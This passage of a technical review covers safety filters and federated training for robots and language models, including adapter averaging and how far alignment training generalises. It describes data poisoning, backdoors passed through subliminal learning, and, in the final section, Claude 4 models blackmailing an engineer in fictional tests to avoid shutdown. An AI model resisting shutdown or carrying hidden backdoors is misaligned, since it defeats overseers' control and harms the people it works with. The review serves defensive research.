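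AnySafe uses a world model that represents camera images as lists of numbers and predicts how these change with the robot's actions. Another network learns to measure how similar two situations are in ways that matter for failure, such as the position of an object. The more the current situation resembles the photograph, the lower the safety margin. During training, the researchers use random images from the world model's data as constraints, so the filter learns V for many possible constraints at once.

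A threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. The researchers label pairs of images that show the same failure, then set the threshold so that it should recognise a given proportion of such pairs, for instance 90 per cent. This procedure, called conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee for the similarity measure, but not for V, which the filter only approximates.

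In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues started a car from 250 states in which it could still avoid the forbidden area. The safe policy from AnySafe, an image-based filter whose constraint can be changed, kept the car out in 92.4 per cent of runs, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained on a single fixed constraint. The difference is only four runs, so the ability to change constraints didn't noticeably reduce safety. However, AnySafe classified about 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's rate. A flexible filter that received exact positions instead of images kept the car out in 98.8 per cent of runs.

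Changing the threshold let the researchers adjust how conservative the filter was without retraining it. When they defined the forbidden area as a circle with a radius of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

The researchers also tested AnySafe on a real Franka arm that swept sweets across a table with a brush. They recorded 30 sequences in which an operator pushed the sweets towards a forbidden region, then replayed them with the filter on. The sweets were in the forbidden region less than 2 per cent of the time. AnySafe also recognised a region between two others as unsafe, while three separate filters, each trained for one region, missed it. It can't yet handle constraints unlike any image in the world model's training data, and it needs many labelled examples to learn which similarities matter.

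Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box", which are easier to supply than photographs. In a simulated task of picking up and placing a block, the camera-based version reduced collisions from 76 to 46 per cent of episodes, but the success rate fell from 100 to 40 per cent. A set of separate filters, one for each object, had more collisions (56 per cent) but also more successes (54 per cent). In a table-wiping task, the separate filters had collisions in 58 per cent of episodes, compared with 72 per cent for the single filter.

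The filter transferred poorly to new objects. In another test, the controller steered the arm towards either the forbidden object or a permitted one. With familiar objects, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26 per cent of runs and the permitted one in 74 per cent. With objects the filter had not been trained on, the rates were 52 and 60 per cent, so the filter barely distinguished between the two.

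Defining failure for an arbitrary sentence is also difficult. The researchers used exact distances from the simulator to train the filter, because models that interpret images and text were too unreliable. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate of the eleven they tested, recognised only 56 per cent of the failures.

### What carries over between bodies

Sites can share obstacle positions and the outcomes that count as failure unchanged, because neither depends on the robot. The margin h depends on the robot if any part of its body might hit something, but a site can calculate it from the robot's shape. V also depends on speed, brakes, joint limits and the floor, so a site has to recalculate V or use a network that takes all of this as input.

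CrossSafe's inputs describe the shape and motion of the arms but not their mass or motor strength. If two arms had the same shape and speed but one was slower to stop, CrossSafe would give both the same safety score. The score also would not account for an arm carrying a heavier load than usual.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a stricter division, in which robots share a representation of the scene and a network that predicts what will happen, but each robot keeps its own module for stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and the slopes it can cross. X-Safe, the filter by Beaudin and colleagues, recomputes the safe region for each robot and shares no learned knowledge of danger between them.

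CrossSafe's collision rates are a reason to keep these physical limits separate for now. Recomputing them with X-Safe requires the position and size of every object, while CrossSafe works from camera images. Sites could therefore share a network that finds hazards in images and use each robot's own model to determine which movements avoid them. The shared network could still miss a hazard, but a new robot with weaker brakes would no longer depend on stopping distances learned from other machines.

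## Faults and unwanted traits that spread through shared updates

When several sites run the same network, a failure to detect a hazard affects all of them. In federated training, such a fault can start at a single site, because the server combines that site's update with the others and sends the result to every site. A miscalibrated sensor, a software error or a deliberate attacker can produce a bad update. The server never receives the site's data, so it has little information for detecting bad updates.

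### Medians and trimmed means

Plain averaging has no protection against a bad update. Suppose five sites propose changing one parameter by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −0.8. The mean is 0.64, about a third lower than it would be without the fifth site. If that site had sent −80 instead, the mean would be −15.2 and the shared model would probably be useless.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of any one site. One such rule is the median, the middle value after sorting, which is 1.0 here. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving 0.97. Neither result changes if the fifth site sends −80. For a whole network, the simplest version applies the rule to each parameter separately.

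Theorists usually study such rules under the Byzantine failure model, in which a fraction of the sites, typically less than half, may send anything. The median needs attackers to be a minority, because three attackers among five sites could choose the middle value themselves. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, applied the model to federated reinforcement learning, where nobody had yet studied theoretical guarantees of fault tolerance.

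A central server is a single point of failure. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents one fault-tolerant method with a server and another without, and derives bounds on how much experience each needs. In the experiments, agents learned faster as more of them joined, and the methods tolerated several types of attack.

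Robust rules for combining updates lose some accuracy even when every site is honest. If many updates scatter around the right value in a bell curve, their median is only about as accurate as the mean of two thirds as many updates. The loss can be much larger when sites differ. Suppose three sites each need to change a different parameter, so their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean moves every parameter by a third, but the median of each parameter is zero, so no site gets any of the change it needs.

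### Attackers and strict sites

The fifth site in the first example may not be faulty. Suppose the parameter sets the speed of a delivery cart. Four sites would earn more reward if the cart drove faster, but the fifth has the strictest limit and already exceeds it. Its update of −0.8 is then correct, and is the only one of the five that indicates a violation. With these four other updates, the median is 1.0 whatever the fifth site sends.

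A median can therefore disable the mechanism that makes shared training respect local limits. In the method by Jin and colleagues for private limits, a site that is over budget raises its Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes its updates push harder against the violation. Suppose the fifth site's update is 1 − λ, where 1 is the pull of the reward and λ is now 1.8. With a mean, the cart stops speeding up once λ reaches 5, because the fifth site's update is then −4 and balances the other four. The cart keeps speeding up with a median, however high λ rises.

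The server can't settle the question from the updates alone, since an attacker can also send −0.8. Giving strict sites more influence creates the opposite weakness. Luo and colleagues' rule gives the most weight to the sites with the worst results, so a site could gain influence over everyone else's policy by reporting a false violation. An independent check of the site's costs would help, but it would reveal the information the site wants to keep private.

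Keeping the strictest limits out of the average may be easier. The server can combine the shared parameters with a robust rule while each site enforces its own limit with a safety filter, or with a budget input if training has covered that budget. A site that enforces its limit locally has less need to send extreme updates, so the server is less likely to lose a warning when it discards outliers.

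### Shared adapters for language models

Sites can tune a language model together in much the same way as they train a robot's policy. The text so far is the state, and the next piece of text is the action. Sending billions of parameters every round would be slow, so sites often share an adapter, a small addition to a base model that otherwise stays fixed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common type, the adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ to

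W = W₀ + s B A,

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale. The rank is the width of B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 contains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Averaging an adapter's two matrices, B and A, separately can erase a change that every site made, which can't happen when averaging whole weight matrices. If one site has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1, both add the same amount to the weight, since BA = 1 in each case. But B and A each average to zero, so the combined adapter adds nothing. Starting every round from a common adapter makes this less likely.

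*FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses shared adapters to train models that reason through problems. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for that question. Each site compares an answer only with other answers to the same question, so a small gain on easy questions can produce as large an update as a big gain on hard ones.

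The server therefore weights each site by its progress relative to its own history:

h_i = (R_i − φ_i) / σ_i, with weights proportional to e^(h_i / τ).

R_i is the site's latest average reward, φ_i is a running average of its earlier rewards, and σ_i is the typical size of its changes. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. If one site improves from 0.80 to 0.84 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, with σ at 0.1 for both, their scores are 0.4 and 1.0. At a τ of 1.5, the second site gets about one and a half times the weight of the first.

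Chen and colleagues tested the method with five sites, four models and two sets of questions. It was more accurate overall than the best alternative in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points, although some of these differences are within the variation between runs. On a set of reasoning problems, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 36.8 per cent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 32.8 per cent after ordinary federated averaging, but its accuracy on the simple questions was lower, at 55.4 per cent compared with 60.9 per cent. A site with mostly simple questions would therefore have been better off with the ordinary method.

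The convergence theorem doesn't show that the new weights help. The error that remains after long training is proportional to e^(2 h_max / τ_min), where h_max is the largest possible score and τ_min is the lowest temperature, and this factor is smallest when all sites have equal weights. The weights also depend on rewards that the sites report themselves, so a site that exaggerated its progress would gain influence. The main results measure only accuracy, not whether the models kept their safeguards.

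### Safeguards that fine-tuning weakens

Before release, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that safeguards could weaken even when users fine-tuned a model on ordinary, harmless data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models learned harmful behaviour from data with only a small share of harmful examples, and larger models were significantly more susceptible. One scenario was poor curation, in which harmful examples get into the data by accident, so a site can damage a shared model without meaning to.

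Developers can limit the damage by mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning, or by training the model afterwards on helpful and harmless answers. They can also ask for the bad behaviour openly in the training prompts, so that the model associates it with the request and behaves normally otherwise. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which all three remedies suppressed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when the test prompts contained cues from the training data. A receiving site that tested a repaired model only on its own typical prompts could therefore miss a fault that appears on prompts typical of the site that tuned the model.

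It is also unclear how long repairs last. In a 2026 study, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents search for further training that would correct ten alignment failures. The company described the results as early positive signs but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A site that tunes a repaired model for its own work may be doing that kind of training, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

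### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing harmful examples from the training data doesn't remove every unwanted influence. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment:

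1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the teacher's instruction.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

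The students often named the teacher's animal. In one series, the base model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers, and the most strongly affected student mentioned them in 50.4 per cent. The effect varied between animals, and there was none for dolphins.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The 50.4 per cent figure came from a student that had the same system prompt in training and in the test. It fell to 12.9 per cent when the test had no system prompt. A student trained with a different system prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9 per cent under the model's default prompt. Sites often write their own system prompts, so a model could seem normal at one site and behave very differently at another.

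Animal preferences are harmless, but other traits can pass in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which a student acquired skills as well as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain cue. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a student may also become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of the effect.

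Researchers disagree about whether the effect is specific to adapters. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In a variant of the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training all the parameters did pass on the trait, but in most runs it faded as training continued. The evidence is therefore strongest for small adapters, which are what the sites exchange in Chen and colleagues' method.

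### The role of a common base model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through numbers. An instruction to love cats shifts the values inside the teacher's network in roughly one direction. The shift makes the teacher favour cats in conversation and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns nearly the same shift, which affects its conversations too. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, the transfer almost vanished.

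On this account, the trait passes easily only between copies of one model, because another model represents cats by a different direction. A short calculation, in the spirit of a proof by Cloud and colleagues, shows why a common starting point helps. Let teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs for some input. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

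Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different parameters, the difference in their outputs reflects everything that distinguishes them, and the overlap can be negative.

Federated averaging deliberately starts every round from a common model. This shared starting point also makes it easier for one copy to pick up another's traits from its outputs.

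However, traits can also spread between models that don't share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists from teachers that differed from them in known ways. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did and, among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming it. Pythia and OLMo are families of open language models.

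| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases often required training the student for so long that its general language ability declined, which a site would probably notice. The models were also small and had not been trained as chat assistants.

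Much of the signal in these models lay in how often each number occurred. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first. These lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so a filter that works for one family of models may not work for another.

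Using different base models offers much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, as in distillation between sites. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from a different model than from a teacher made from its own base model. The transfer happened partly because the teacher's probabilities still included a raised value for the word "bear", even though the text contained no animals. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation in a related test, transfer dropped sharply, although some remained between copies of the same model.

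### Using the hidden channel on purpose

*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect to let sites cooperate. Each site tunes its own copy of a common model, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and sends only the answers to a coordinator. The coordinator trains a new copy on the answers from all the sites, so no site has to reveal its data or its adapter.

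In the first test, three sites trained their models to prefer cats, pasta and maple trees respectively. The combined model kept these preferences at an average rate of 94.6 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent when the three adapters were averaged. In the second test, ten sites trained on school mathematics problems. The table also shows how much data each site had to send.

| Model | Correct answers | Data sent per site |
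|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | none |
| Local models, on average | 58.9% | none |
| Average of the adapters | 10.8% | 35.27 MiB |
| Trained on random-number answers | 32.2% | 0.72 MiB |

The numbers transferred far more mathematical skill than the averaged adapters did, with about a fiftieth of the data, but more than half of the skill gained locally was still lost. Averaging may have done poorly partly because the sites combined their adapters only once, after training them separately.

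The coordinator would learn very little about safety by inspecting the messages. If lists of random numbers can carry mathematical skill, they can presumably also carry a weakened safeguard, which nobody could find by reading them. The coordinator would instead have to test the combined model's behaviour, including under the prompts each site used. Fenoglio and colleagues did not test for unwanted traits, and they note that hiding the adapters does not guarantee privacy.

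### Harmless parts, harmful mixture

Testing each site's contribution separately may not be enough either. Clarke and colleagues studied poisoned data that had little or no effect when a model trained on it alone, but gave the model a hidden backdoor when clean data of a similar kind was added. The effect appeared in language models and in a small image classifier, and in one experiment the hidden behaviour was broad misalignment.

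They attribute this to the contrast that clean data provide. A model trained only on the poisoned data can't identify which feature of the examples goes with the unwanted behaviour, so it learns little. The clean examples share most of those features but not the behaviour, which helps the model identify the one that matters. Adding clean data therefore doesn't always dilute the effect of poisoned data, though developers might expect it to.

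If sites pool their data, an auditor could therefore approve every contribution and still miss the danger in the mixture. The experiments combined the data in a single training run, so they don't show that averaging updates from separate sites has the same effect. They also used two small language models and data that the researchers had constructed. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source of the data, such as a site's own templates, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this.

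Robust aggregation was not designed for this problem. A median can discard an update that stands out, but one that has almost no effect on its own may not stand out.

### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case in which good behaviour did not carry over to new conditions. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. But in fictional tests where the Claude 4 models acted on their own with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers concluded that the safety training had not adequately covered such situations, and that the models fell back on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction.

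The most direct remedy worked poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples included more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

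A very different dataset, one twenty-eighth the size, did equally well. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant does not face the dilemma itself and uses no tools. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on examples that resembled the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

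Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training gave a further small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. This resembles domain randomisation because it varies the training conditions without changing the task.

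However, Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that training on test-like examples improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good score on a familiar test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at a new site, especially if the developer trained it on similar cases.

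Small details of a deployment can affect a model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A company that runs a shared model under its own brand name may therefore get less benefit from the original safety training, so it should test the model under that name.

The improvements from the constitution documents survived a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage was aimed at harmless behaviour. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a hospital or a bank then tuned the model on its own tasks, where the rewards may have nothing to do with safety.
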